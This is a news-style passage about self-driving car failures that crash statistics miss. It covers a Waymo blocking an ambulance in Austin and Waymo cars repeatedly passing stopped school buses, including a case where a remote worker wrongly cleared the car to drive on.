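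Crash statistics leave out most failures of this kind. They also leave out an incident in which a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and those in which self-driving cars illegally passed school buses.

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign. A person learning to drive can read this rule once and apply it to almost any bus. The Austin school district recorded about 20 violations by Waymo cars in autumn 2025. Waymo updated the software of more than 3,000 cars, and the district provided buses so the company could record their lights and signs, but the violations continued in January. In one case, according to federal investigators, the car stopped and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.
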